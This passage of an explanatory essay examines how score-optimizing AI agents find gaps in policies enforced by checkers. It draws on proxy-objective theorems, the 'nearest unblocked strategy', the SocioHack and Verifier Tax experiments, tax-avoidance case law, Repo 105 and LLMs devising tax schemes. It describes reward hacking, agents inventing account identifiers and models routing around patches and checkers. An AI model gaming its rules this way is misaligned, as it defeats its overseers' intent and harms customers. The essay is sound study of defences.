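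Cao's audit gives some evidence from between these extremes. From the text alone, Cao found 15 loopholes in the airline's policy and two in an online retailer's. The airline's loopholes affected seven of its 50 test tasks. The retailer's affected none of its 114, because the software closed them. For example, the retailer's policy doesn't specify whether a customer can cancel an order after changing its items, but changing the items gives the order a new status, and the tools then reject any further changes. The retailer's rules are easy to build into tools because they mostly depend on a single status. The airline's depend on cabin, insurance, membership and several other facts at once, and its policy states that the booking system does not check whether a passenger qualifies for a cancellation or compensation. Since the airline had both the more complicated policy and the more permissive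 tools, the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the difference.

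## Why strong search finds gaps that ordinary use does not

A gap in a policy can go unnoticed for a long time because ordinary runs of an agent rarely come near it. An optimizer is any process that selects the highest-scoring option from many, so it is far more likely to end up in the gap if doing so raises the score.

### One plan in 10,000

Suppose the refund agent can choose among a huge number of plans that the checker permits, and one in 10,000 of them is harmful. If the agent picks a plan at random, the chance of harm is 0.01%. If it draws n plans independently, the chance that at least one of them is harmful is

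> 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

For 100,000 draws, that comes to about 99.995%. On average, ten of the 100,000 plans will be harmful.

The agent still has to choose one of the plans it has sampled, and its choice depends on how the harmful plans score. The table gives the chance that the top-scoring plan is harmful.

| Plans compared | If harmful plans score highest | If the score is unrelated to harm | If harmful plans score lowest |
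|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.01% | practically 0 |

Search makes an agent more dangerous when harmful plans score higher. For example, if a shop scores its refund agent on speed, a harmful action such as issuing store credit can raise the agent's score. Search makes the agent safer when harm lowers the score. If the score is unrelated to harm, an agent that compares 100,000 plans is no more dangerous than one that picks a plan at random.

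A gap can survive testing. With the same numbers, a trial of 1,000 random runs would miss the harmful plans about 90% of the time. In 100,000 runs of ordinary use without search, about ten would go wrong, and the shop might blame bad luck. An agent that compared 100,000 plans before every run and kept the best-scoring one would choose a harmful plan practically every time.

Real agents don't fit these assumptions exactly. An LLM that writes 100,000 plans repeats itself, so it produces fewer distinct plans than 100,000 independent draws would. But a search that uses the scores of earlier plans to choose what to try next can reach a rare plan in far fewer tries. The agent also has to predict scores well enough to notice that a harmful plan would score well. If harm raises the score only on average, the risk lies between the "score highest" and "unrelated" columns. The calculation also assumes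 that the policy permits some harmful plans, and if it permits none, more search will not find one.

### Objectives that leave something out

When a score omits something people value, causing harm tends to raise the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the state of the world by L attributes, and people want more of each. The agent's objective, which they call a proxy, refers to only J of these attributes, where J < L. A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute. Once the agent reaches this limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

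Their preliminary result is that if the agent's optimization settles on a state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor. The agent could lower it a little and use the room this frees under the limit to raise an attribute that counts towards its objective. This would raise its score, so the agent could not yet have reached the best state for that objective.

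Having some attributes at their floors might be tolerable. The main theorem gives two conditions under which it is not:

- For every level of utility u, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and give people at least u is compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

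Under these conditions, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes people's utility down to u or lower. This holds for any u if the floor is low enough for that u, whichever J attributes the designers put in the objective and whatever algorithm the agent uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that the guarantee fails without compactness.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a small example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. The feasible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither attribute can fall below 0, and true utility is x + y. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An agent told to maximize happiness alone ends with x at 4.25 and y at 0. True utility is then 4.25, down from 6 if both attributes started at 3, but up slightly from 4 if both started at 2.

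The floor on beauty limited the harm in this example. If beauty could fall to −10, the agent would take it there, because that would raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32. The agent would give up ten units of something people value to gain 0.07 units of what it was told to maximize, leaving total utility at about −5.7.

Neth concludes that the theorem proves less than it seems to, because it doesn't establish that real floors are low. The compactness condition also excludes every utility function that limits how bad things can get, including many reasonable ones. Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today and that every feasible state in which it hits the floor is worse than today. Together with the preliminary result, this implies that maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.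 The condition is plausible for most things people care about, but like the original theorem, the result is about the long run and doesn't indicate how soon the decline begins.

A checker limits what the agent can do to raise its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an agent must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, and the objective matches people's preferences over the remaining attributes, any gain in the objective is a real gain. A policy can prevent changes to the attributes its rules protect. But nobody can list every attribute, and a strong optimizer will tend to sacrifice those that appear in neither the objective nor the rules. At the refund desk, for example, the score covers speed and the rule covers large refunds, but neither covers store credit.

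Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, compare a capable optimizer with an agent that acts at random to illustrate that the danger comes from competence. In their informal example, an untrained neural network controls a humanoid robot's joints. The robot will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. If the robot is instead superintelligent and maximizes a randomly chosen function of its camera images, it may rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

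Their theorem gives a lower bound on how much information the objective must contain about people's real preferences for a perfect optimizer to be safe. The bound is D/a bits, where a is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far a safe level of performance lies above what optimizing a random objective would achieve. For example, if the safe level is 0.5, the random level is 0.01 and a is one in a million, D is about 2.3 and the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits.

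That is under 300 kilobytes, tiny next to an LLM's training data. Marklund and colleagues think far more is needed. They estimate that describing one outcome for an agent that maintains a company's software might take terabytes, and that the objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case some prove unattainable. But the theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. An extended version allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes and none between groups. People's preferences have far more structure than that, so the theorem supports the direction of the argument better than any particular number. Marklund and colleagues also prove that under mild conditions, even an objective with very little information can do some good if the agent optimizes it only gently.

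### The nearest unblocked strategy

When people find that an agent has used a gap, they usually forbid what it did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, called the likely result the "nearest unblocked strategy". According to the entry of that name on Arbital, a website of technical explanations, an agent that ranks plan X highest and finds X ruled out may turn to the most similar plan that is still allowed, since that plan keeps most of what made X score well.

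The entry describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers penalize that, so it considers cocaine. They penalize all the prohibited drugs, so it considers inventing a new one. After several more rounds it goes back to helping with the garbage and everyone is satisfied, until it becomes capable enough to find another unwelcome option. Good behaviour after a fix is therefore weak evidence that the fix was sufficient, because the agent may not have thought of the next plan yet.

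According to Arbital, we should expect this pattern only under three conditions. First, the agent has to choose plans by their results, or by some other criterion that a similar plan would also meet. Second, the setting has to be too rich for anyone to list all the similar plans. In noughts and crosses, one can check every square and confirm that none is a disguised version of the centre, but many chemicals resemble heroin. Third, the designers must be unable to define exactly what they value. However complicated chess is, chess programs avoid the problem because checkmate has an exact definition.

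An agent behind a checker can meet all these preconditions. If the managers extend the refund rule to cover store credit, an agent that still gains by avoiding the supervisor might turn to repeated small refunds. Arbital points out that people and firms often respond to new laws in the same way when they expect to be held only to the letter of the law, a problem for which courts and legislatures have developed remedies.

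A commenter on the entry accepted the reasoning but doubted that it would matter in practice, arguing that reasonable people won't build a system to maximize an explicit goal minus a list of exceptions because that design is hopeless for many other reasons too. LLM agents do not usually have an explicit goal in their code. But a developer who trains an agent to get high scores and then puts a checker in front of its tools has built something close to that design, with training supplying the goal and the policy supplying the exceptions.

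Arbital recommends letting an AI choose only among approved kinds of plan, rather than letting it do anything that isn't forbidden. Cedar's denial by default is a step in this direction, but an agent can still combine approved actions into a plan that nobody considered.

### Knowing the rules

How quickly an agent finds a gap also depends on what it knows about the policy. Suppose the policy permits only one in 100 of the plans that the agent thinks of. If the agent doesn't know the rules, it has to submit about ten million plans to get 100,000 past the checker, and it leaves a long record of refusals that the shop could notice. If it knows the rules, it can discard the forbidden plans itself, so it submits far fewer and may leave no refusals.

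Keeping the rules secret is still a poor defence. An agent often needs them to do its job, so developers put them in its instructions. Even when a rule is secret, each refusal reveals something about where the limit lies. Security engineers therefore assume that an attacker knows how the system works. This is known as Kerckhoffs's principle. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains a full description of it. Only the key, which is easy to replace, needs to be secret.

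Moon and Varshney's containment theorem meets this standard for the rules it covers, since it holds even for an agent that has read the policy. A system doesn't meet the standard if its safety depends on the agent not finding a gap in the requirements. For example, if the shop is safe only because its agent hasn't thought of store credit, an agent that can read the rules and compare plans can discover that option.

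An agent doesn't need to be hostile to exploit these gaps. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes the problem as one in which a user's request leaves some wishes unstated, and the easiest plan that satisfies the literal request is one the user would not have accepted. Because the unstated wishes don't affect how the agent ranks its plans, screening agents for bad intentions would not remove this problem.

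### SocioHack

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether an LLM rewarded for doing well under a set of rules would discover loopholes without being asked to look for them. They built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration.

Thirty-two of the systems are historical. Liu and colleagues took real regulations whose loopholes were later closed by amendments, removed the amendments, and used them as reference answers. Another 20 are synthetic, with loopholes that an LLM was instructed to insert and people then checked. The last 20 are versions of the synthetic systems set in fictional places, such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance, with the same underlying rules and loopholes.

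The model under test, Qwen3-30B-A3B, received the text of the rules, the scoring criteria and any patches added so far, but not the list of actions the simulator recognized or the formulas for their effects. In each round it wrote six plans. A second LLM, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into actions, worked out their consequences from a fixed description of the environment, and calculated a score. A plan that broke a patch earned nothing, and a plan that beat the previous best score earned extra. After each round, the system added a patch to the rules for every successful loophole.

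Liu and colleagues compared four ways of using the same budget of 60 plans per system:

- Reinforcement learning adjusted the model after each round so that it became more likely to write high-scoring plans.
- Best-of-N drew all 60 plans at once from the unmodified model, with no feedback.
- IterPrompt showed the unmodified model the growing list of patches.
- EvoPrompt kept the best plans and had an LLM combine and alter them, in imitation of evolution.

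The evaluation measured each method's recall, the share of known amendments for which it found the matching loophole, and its precision, the share of its plans that matched a known amendment.

| Method | Recall, historical | Precision, historical | Recall, synthetic | Recall, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Best-of-N | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
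| IterPrompt | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

On the historical systems, reinforcement learning did best on both measures. It beat Best-of-N on recall by only 7.5 percentage points, so a model with no special training could find most of these loopholes in 60 attempts. Reinforcement learning had no clear advantage on the planted loopholes, and Best-of-N and EvoPrompt both beat it on the fictional systems. Liu and colleagues explain that a system built around one planted loophole gives little reward for further adaptation once the model has found it, while real regulations have several weak points that interact. Four other open models trained the same way recovered between 46% and 52% of the historical amendments, so the result doesn't depend on one model.

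The patches made success harder but did not stop new loopholes from appearing. When Liu and colleagues extended five historical systems from 10 rounds to 100, scores in most peaked early, but the number of distinct loopholes kept growing, reaching 12 to 65 per system. Many later plans kept the mechanism of an earlier one and changed only enough to fit the wording of the patch, much as Arbital would predict. Liu and colleagues attribute this to patches that addressed the visible source of points but not the underlying mechanism. By the final round, however, the pass rate was 17% in one system and zero in the other four.

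Safeguards aimed at the model had little effect. It often refused when Liu and colleagues asked it outright to hack the system, but almost never when they asked it to earn a high score, even though the resulting plans exploited similar weaknesses. When asked to review its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes. Making the penalties in the scoring criteria 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but hardly changed the total number found. In three high-stakes systems, the best of several changes to training reduced average recall from 70% to 57%.

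One limit of these results is that LLMs served as both simulator and judge. The model might have learned to write plans that the simulator scores highly instead of finding real loopholes, so Liu and colleagues tested whether it could predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, which makes that explanation less likely. People accepted the simulator's reading of a plan in 89.8% of their judgments. The judge's verdict matched the human one on 93 of 100 pairs of plans and amendments, though the two people who first labelled the pairs agreed with each other on only 83.

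Memory is harder to rule out, because the historical loopholes were public and may have appeared in the model's training data. In the system based on drug patents, the model's discoveries followed the order of real reforms, from a 2003 statute to a 2013 Supreme Court decision and then to bills that Congress has not passed. Liu and colleagues treat this as a sign that the search can retrace the development of the law, but a model trained on the history of patent reform could produce the same sequence. The model also found loopholes in the fictional systems, where memory is less of a concern. However, an LLM planted those loopholes using ten well-known types, so the model may have recognized the type even if it had never seen the case.

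The experiment also tested only written plans, each a single piece of text that an LLM judged for compliance with the rules. An agent carrying out a plan would have to deal with officials, competitors and delays that the simulator simplified or left out. SocioHack is therefore evidence that optimizing for a score leads a model towards requirement gaps in written rules, but it does not measure how often an agent would succeed in exploiting them. It also did not include a formally verified checker.

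### The verifier tax

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied agents with and without a checker on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent takes simulated actions to serve the customers of an airline and an online retailer. They ran 2,970 conversations. In one design, the agent called its tools directly. In two others, an LLM reviewed each action before it took effect and sent unacceptable ones back for revision. One reviewer applied general standards, and the other also had the company's rules.

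At best, the reviewer stopped 94.1% of non-compliant proposals, with GPT-OSS-20B as the agent in the retail setting. Yet safe success, the share of conversations in which the agent completed the task without breaking a rule, was below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, design and setting. In nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative. Review also roughly doubled or tripled the amount of text the models processed, which is the "tax" in the paper's title.

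Safe success was just as rare without a reviewer, between 0% and 2.6%, so these results don't show agents outwitting their checker. Both models were small, with about 20 billion and 9 billion parameters, and they completed at most 29% of the tasks even when rule-breaking didn't count against them. The reviewer was the same small model in another role. There was no proof that it applied the rules, and its mistakes were evaluation gaps of the kind that a sound proof would exclude.

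The most common violation was an invented identifier. In one conversation, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up an account under a made-up name and postcode, and the test system accepted them. With GPT-OSS-20B, 93.7% of all retail conversations contained an invented identifier. Even if every conversation without a reviewer had one, about nine in ten of those with a reviewer must have had one too. An interception rate of 94.1% is therefore possible only if it excludes most invented identifiers. Sah and colleagues observe that a reviewer working from text alone has trouble tracking where an identifier came from. They propose a conventional program that rejects any identifier the agent did not obtain from an earlier step.

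Such a program would be more reliable because its criterion is exact and it can read the facts it needs. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour. They find that rules and formal methods can give strong guarantees when the criteria and the assumptions about the world fit the task, while a trained model's verdicts depend on how well it generalizes beyond its training data.

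One rule in the experiment could have let violations through by design. After three rejections in a row, the system accepted the agent's last proposal so that the conversation could continue. This happened in only 28 conversations, and when Sah and colleagues counted those as failures, only one success was lost. In all 28, the reviewer gave the same reason all three times, which suggests that the agent was stuck and not searching for a way around the rule.

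## What tax and financial regulation show about rules and their purpose

Tests of how LLMs exploit written rules go back only a few years. Tax law has a much longer record of capable people searching published rules for gaps, often with very large sums at stake. Advisers look for the cheapest way to comply, and court reports describe what happened when they found one the legislature had not wanted.

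Lawyers distinguish evasion, which breaks a rule, from avoidance, which obeys the rule in a way that defeats its purpose. A shopkeeper who leaves cash sales out of a tax return is evading tax. This relies on something like a model gap, because the return looks correct but doesn't match the real sales. Avoidance relies on a requirement gap, because everything on the return can be true and the legislature would still object to the result.

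### Rules and standards

How easy a law is to avoid depends partly on when its content is decided. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls a law a rule if its content is fixed before people act, and a standard if a judge or official decides the content afterwards. "Do not drive faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, while "Do not drive faster than is reasonable" is a standard, because a driver learns for certain what was reasonable only when a court rules on it.

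Rules usually take more effort to write than standards, because somebody has to work out the answers in advance. Standards take more effort to use, because everyone they affect has to predict what a judge will decide, and the judge then has to decide it. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. Rules therefore make sense for acts that happen millions of times a year, while for a very rare act it may take less effort to wait until a case comes up.

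Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as separate from whether the law is a rule or a standard. People often complain that rules are crude because they forbid some harmless acts and permit some harmful ones, but a rule can be as detailed as its drafters' resources allow, and a judge can apply a standard crudely. Still, drafters can add detail only for the cases they think of, while a judge sees the actual case.

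David Weisbach's *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) argues that rare cases need different treatment in tax because taxpayers choose their transactions with the law in mind. If a rule gives the right result for 999 kinds of transaction and the wrong one for a single kind that hardly anyone uses, the error would barely matter in most areas of law. But tax advisers find that transaction and recommend it, so it is no longer rare. Adding a rule against it makes the law longer but still open to exploitation, because the new rule has rare errors of its own.

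Weisbach's solution was to keep the rules fairly simple and back them with an anti-abuse standard, which lets a court refuse the benefit of a transaction that exploits an error in the rules. The standard never affects most taxpayers, who can rely on the rules, but people who look for errors to exploit can no longer be sure of keeping the tax benefit.

### Gregory v. Helvering

American courts applied something like an anti-abuse standard long before Congress wrote one into the tax code. The classic case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If United had given her the shares, she would have owed tax on a dividend, which would have been much higher than tax on a capital gain.

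Instead, on 18 September 1928, she set up a new company, Averill. Three days later, United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its shares to her. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, which had done no other business, and received its only assets, the Monitor shares. She sold them at once for $133,333.33 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88.

The tax law of the time exempted shares that an owner received in a corporate reorganization. It defined a reorganization to include a transfer of assets from one company to another if the first company or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. United had transferred assets to Averill, and Gregory controlled Averill, so the transfer met the definition. The Board of Tax Appeals ruled in her favour.

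The Second Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934). Judge Learned Hand agreed that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax. But he held that a transaction can match the dictionary definition of every term in a statute and still not be what Congress meant to cover.

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with Hand. The justices set Gregory's motive aside and considered whether what she did "was the thing which the statute intended". The exemption applied to transfers under "a plan of reorganization", which they took to mean reorganizing a business. Averill never had a business. Although Averill was validly created and the transfer followed the terms of the definition, the Court ruled that Gregory should be taxed as if she had received a dividend.

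The justices could reach this result partly because the word "reorganization" had an ordinary meaning they could rely on. A checker given only the formal definition would have approved the transfer, because a formula about who controls which company doesn't include that ordinary meaning.

### The economic substance test

In later cases, courts developed this reasoning into the economic substance doctrine, which Congress added to the tax code in March 2010 as section 7701(o). Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it meets two conditions:

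- It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effect on federal income tax.
- The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, apart from that effect.

A taxpayer whose transaction fails the economic substance test loses the tax benefit and owes a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the transaction was not disclosed. Liability is strict, so good faith is no defence (Tax Controversy 360, *IRS Changes Position on Approval for Assertion of Codified Economic Substance Doctrine*, 2022).

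The Tenth Circuit's April 2026 decision in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* was the first federal appeals ruling on the codified test, according to *Tenth Circuit Upholds Controversial Application of the Economic Substance Doctrine* by McElroy, Forst and colleagues. Liberty Global, Inc. is an American company that had a British parent and a majority stake in a Belgian telecommunications business. A 2017 tax law used one test to decide whether a foreign company counted as American-controlled. It used another, based on who owned the company on the last day of the year, to decide whether an American owner owed tax on certain profits. The company and its advisers called this a "last day of year rule/mismatch" and designed a four-step plan around it, codenamed Project Soy. The final plan was the sixteenth version.

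The first three steps created $4.8 billion in profits that existed only for American tax purposes. In the last step, the group sold its stake in the Belgian business to the British parent. The company used those profits to claim a $2.4 billion deduction that cancelled its gain, then sued for a refund of almost $110 million.

For the purposes of the appeal, the government did not dispute that every step complied mechanically with the tax code. The company admitted that the first three steps failed both parts of the economic substance test, and it did not argue that Congress had intended the deduction. The only question was whether the economic substance doctrine was "relevant", a term whose meaning section 7701(o) leaves to earlier case law. Two of the three judges held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to obtain a benefit Congress did not intend. They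 rejected the company's argument that the doctrine is only an aid to interpretation and can't override the literal terms of the code.

The government had also tried to close the gap with a more specific rule, a 2019 Treasury regulation against such deductions that applied retroactively from the start of 2018. The trial court struck it down because the Treasury had not first invited public comment. At least in that court, the general standard worked even though the specific rule had failed.

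### Canada's general anti-avoidance rule

Several countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which in Kaplow's terms is mostly a standard. Canada has had one since 1988. For most of its history, it applied to a transaction that produced a tax benefit and was not carried out mainly for some other genuine purpose. The courts could deny the benefit if the transaction misused or abused the provisions it relied on. To decide this, they compared the result with what they called the object, spirit and purpose of those provisions.

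The Supreme Court of Canada applied the rule in *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023). A struggling company had about $90 million in unused losses and other deductions but too little income to use them. Canadian law lets a company set old losses against later profits. To prevent people from buying failed companies for their losses, it restricts this once someone else acquires control. Courts had long defined control as holding enough votes to elect a majority of the board.

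An investment firm used a contract to gain much of the power and benefit of controlling a company with old tax losses, without acquiring enough votes for legal control. The company then raised $100 million from the public, started a new investment business and set its old losses against the profits. Nobody had acquired control as the courts defined it, so the wording of the restriction on using losses after a change of control did not cover the arrangement.

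The Supreme Court nevertheless disallowed the deductions by seven votes to one. The majority found that the restriction existed to stop unrelated investors from taking over a company to use its losses in another business, and that the contract had the same effect as such a takeover. In her dissent, Justice Suzanne Côté argued that Parliament had deliberately chosen a test based on votes, which was narrower but easier to predict.

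Control in this sense is nearly as exact as the refund desk's $100 limit. The Canadian court could enforce the purpose behind the test only because a separate law allowed it to look beyond the test.

### The price in certainty

The main objection to anti-abuse standards is that people can't plan around a law if its content is decided only after they act. Judge Allison Eid made this argument in her dissent in *Liberty Global*. TaxProf Blog's *Liberty Global and the Economic Substance Problem* (2026) reports that she accepted that Congress had not intended the company to benefit from the gap, but thought that the economic substance doctrine should apply only where the statute contains a term about economic reality or the taxpayer's motive, and that it is not a court's job to correct drafting errors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* quotes her warning that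 the majority had given the government "a blank check" to disallow transactions it dislikes.

Business groups also complained about fairness. One argued that companies could face strict penalties under an inconsistent doctrine without fair notice of the standard, according to Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global*. In August 2026, the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case, with three judges dissenting. American courts disagree even about when to apply the standard. In *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), the US Tax Court, unlike the Tenth Circuit, required a decision on relevance separate from the two-part test, as the National Law Review explains.

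It can also be hard to work out what a legislature intended. The deduction in *Liberty Global* existed to let companies bring foreign profits home without further American tax. As TaxProf Blog points out, Project Soy did that, if the deduction's purpose is described broadly enough. The trial judge described the purpose more narrowly, as a deduction only for profits exempt from certain other taxes, and on that description the plan was abusive. Much ordinary tax planning probably also goes beyond what Congress intended.

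One reply is that the uncertainty falls mostly on people who seek it out. Liberty Global's executives went ahead knowing that the Treasury could close the mismatch retroactively, so it is hard to see them as innocent planners whom the court caught without warning. Another reply, which TaxProf Blog also gives, is that well-advised taxpayers can find gaps faster than Congress or the Treasury can close them. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi offers a third in *The substantive canons of tax law*. He accepts that the present doctrines cause confusion and proposes treating them as presumptions about what a tax statute means, which the statute's text or purpose can rebut. Judges would then have to focus on the law in question as well as the taxpayer's facts, though they could still disagree about the law's purpose.

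The fairness objection seems stronger against penalties than against the loss of a deduction. A company that loses only the deduction pays the tax it would have owed without the scheme. But without a penalty, trying a scheme costs little beyond the advisers' fees. Suppose a scheme saves an amount S, the authorities catch and defeat it with probability p, and the penalty is a fraction f of the tax saved. Ignoring fees, interest and reputation, the expected gain is

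> (1 − p)S − pfS

This is positive whenever p is below 1/(1 + f). With no penalty, the scheme is worth trying unless defeat is certain. With a 20% penalty, it is worth trying if the risk of defeat is below about 83%, and with a 40% penalty, below about 71%. Canada's rule carried no penalty of its own until 2024, when Parliament added one of 25% of the tax benefit. Even at these rates, penalties deter only if the authorities catch most schemes.

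### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

Financial regulation has the same problem, and the damage can be harder to undo. Banks often borrow through a repurchase agreement, or repo, in which they sell bonds for cash and promise to buy them back a few days later. Accountants normally treat this as a loan, so the bank's accounts show both the bonds and the debt. A former American accounting rule, SFAS 140, allowed a bank to record a sale instead if it had given up effective control of the bonds. Whether it had given up control depended partly on whether it held enough cash to buy replacements if the other side failed to return them.

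The investment bank Lehman Brothers used a type of repo called Repo 105, in which it handed over assets worth at least 105% of the cash it received. Lehman argued that the cash would not be enough to buy replacements, so it had given up control of the assets and could record a sale. It used the cash to pay other debts shortly before the end of each quarter, which made the bank look smaller and less indebted in its published accounts. A few days later, it borrowed again and bought the assets back.

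Lehman filed for bankruptcy in September 2008. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed examiner, published his report in March 2010. It gives the amounts that Lehman removed from its balance sheet in this way and the effect on its net leverage, a measure of a bank's assets relative to its own capital.

| End of quarter | Removed from balance sheet | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
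|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Investors and rating agencies were watching Lehman's leverage closely, so the bank had a strong reason to lower the published figure without reducing the underlying risk. Improving the measure in this way would be called reward hacking in an AI agent. Lehman's financial controller told Valukas that there was "no substance to the transactions" and that their only purpose was to reduce the balance sheet. No American law firm would give Lehman the legal opinion it needed to record the repos as sales, so it relied on an opinion from a London firm under English law.

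Valukas thought he did not need to settle whether Lehman had met the text of SFAS 140, because accounts can follow a particular accounting rule and still mislead investors about the company as a whole. Lehman had not disclosed the practice, and Valukas concluded that the evidence was enough to support claims against several senior executives and the auditor, Ernst & Young. In 2011 the accounting standards board removed the test of replacement cash from the rule. In 2015, more than six years after Lehman went bankrupt, Ernst & Young paid $10 million to settle a lawsuit by New York's attorney general. The requirement not to mislead gave lawyers grounds to act afterwards, but the figures stayed uncorrected while investors were relying on them.

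### AI systems as loophole finders

People found all these gaps, and hiring experts to find them is expensive. AI could make the search much cheaper. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested how well LLMs understand and invent tax-avoidance strategies. They assembled 36 known American strategies, 29 of them from the tax authority's public list of suspect transactions. Public sources leave out the details on purpose, so an expert needed at least nine hours to reconstruct and check each strategy.

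Several tests measured whether models could tell good strategies from bad ones. In one, an expert changed a single step in each of 36 strategies so that it could not work. The models were then asked whether the broken strategies were at least potentially viable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 14 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20. The models did better when asked whether the strategies were correct, but that result is weak evidence of their ability because Blair-Stanek and colleagues had revised the broken steps until these three models rejected all of them. In another test, the models had to supply a missing step, and the best model's answer was a full match in slightly over half the cases.

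The hardest task was to devise a whole strategy from the relevant legal texts, some background facts and the taxpayer's goal. Two earlier models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each made 36 attempts, and a tax expert graded each attempt from 0 to 3. A strategy earned a 3 if it worked under the legal texts provided, met the goal and was commercially realistic, even if it differed from the known strategy.

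| Model | Strategies graded 3 | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 11 of 36 | 1.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 of 36 | 1.23 |

One of o1-preview's successful strategies appears to be new. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions, tax authority documents and other sources and found no earlier description of it. They could not rule out that the model's training data included a confidential planning document describing it, but they thought this unlikely because advisers guard such documents closely.

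No model produced working strategies consistently, but someone looking for a loophole needs only one success, provided they can recognize it. The models were weak at this too. When newer models graded a sample of the strategies, their grades had a correlation of only 0.30 to 0.48 with the expert's, so a user would still have needed a human expert to pick out the good ones. The models also received the relevant laws and a goal already shown to be achievable, which removed much of the search. The expert graded each strategy against the texts provided, so a grade of 3 does not mean that the strategy would survive a challenge under the economic substance doctrine.

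The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than those in the study, so present systems would probably succeed more often. In SocioHack, a 2026 experiment, a trained model recovered most of the known loopholes in a set of real regulations, which also suggests that this kind of search is feasible.

Another approach is to translate the law into a formal language and have a conventional program search for loopholes. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, tested this on the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a tax scheme that multinational companies used from about 2000 to 2020. They wrote a small set of company and tax laws as logical rules, each with a reference to its legal source. A state in their model records where each company is based and managed, who owns it, and who holds or licenses its intellectual property. Actions create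 subsidiaries or move and license that property. A plan's score is the group's profit after tax, less the cost of setting up the companies.

Their program sampled many plans and compared those that did business in the same four countries. These plans were economically equivalent, so the law should have taxed them roughly equally, but profit after tax fell in sharp steps from one group of plans to the next. This suggested that some corporate structures used a loophole. Plans in the most profitable group used two provisions of Dutch tax law about three times on average, while the average in every other group was less than once. A second program then identified the features the high-profit plans shared, which included the essential structure of the known scheme.

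The test shows that search can find a loophole in formal rules without being given an example of it. It is weaker evidence that the method would find unknown loopholes, because Fratrič and colleagues chose the countries, laws and actions with this scheme in mind. They identify the main bottleneck as translating legal conditions into logic, which even the larger LLMs they tried did not do reliably enough. A company that has already written its agent's policy in a formal language has completed this step, and its staff could search the policy for loopholes before an agent does.

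### Courts and checkers

Like taxpayers, agents behind a checker can search the rules for gaps, and the tax cases show that precise drafting doesn't eliminate those gaps. Gregory met a detailed definition, the investors in Deans Knight stayed below an exact threshold, and Liberty Global used a mismatch between two provisions that each worked as written.

Regulations and formal policies are less alike in how they are enforced. A court can consider what a law was for, hear evidence about what happened and reverse the result years later. A formal checker has to decide before the action, using only the policy and the recorded state. It would have had to approve every step of Project Soy, because each one complied with the text.

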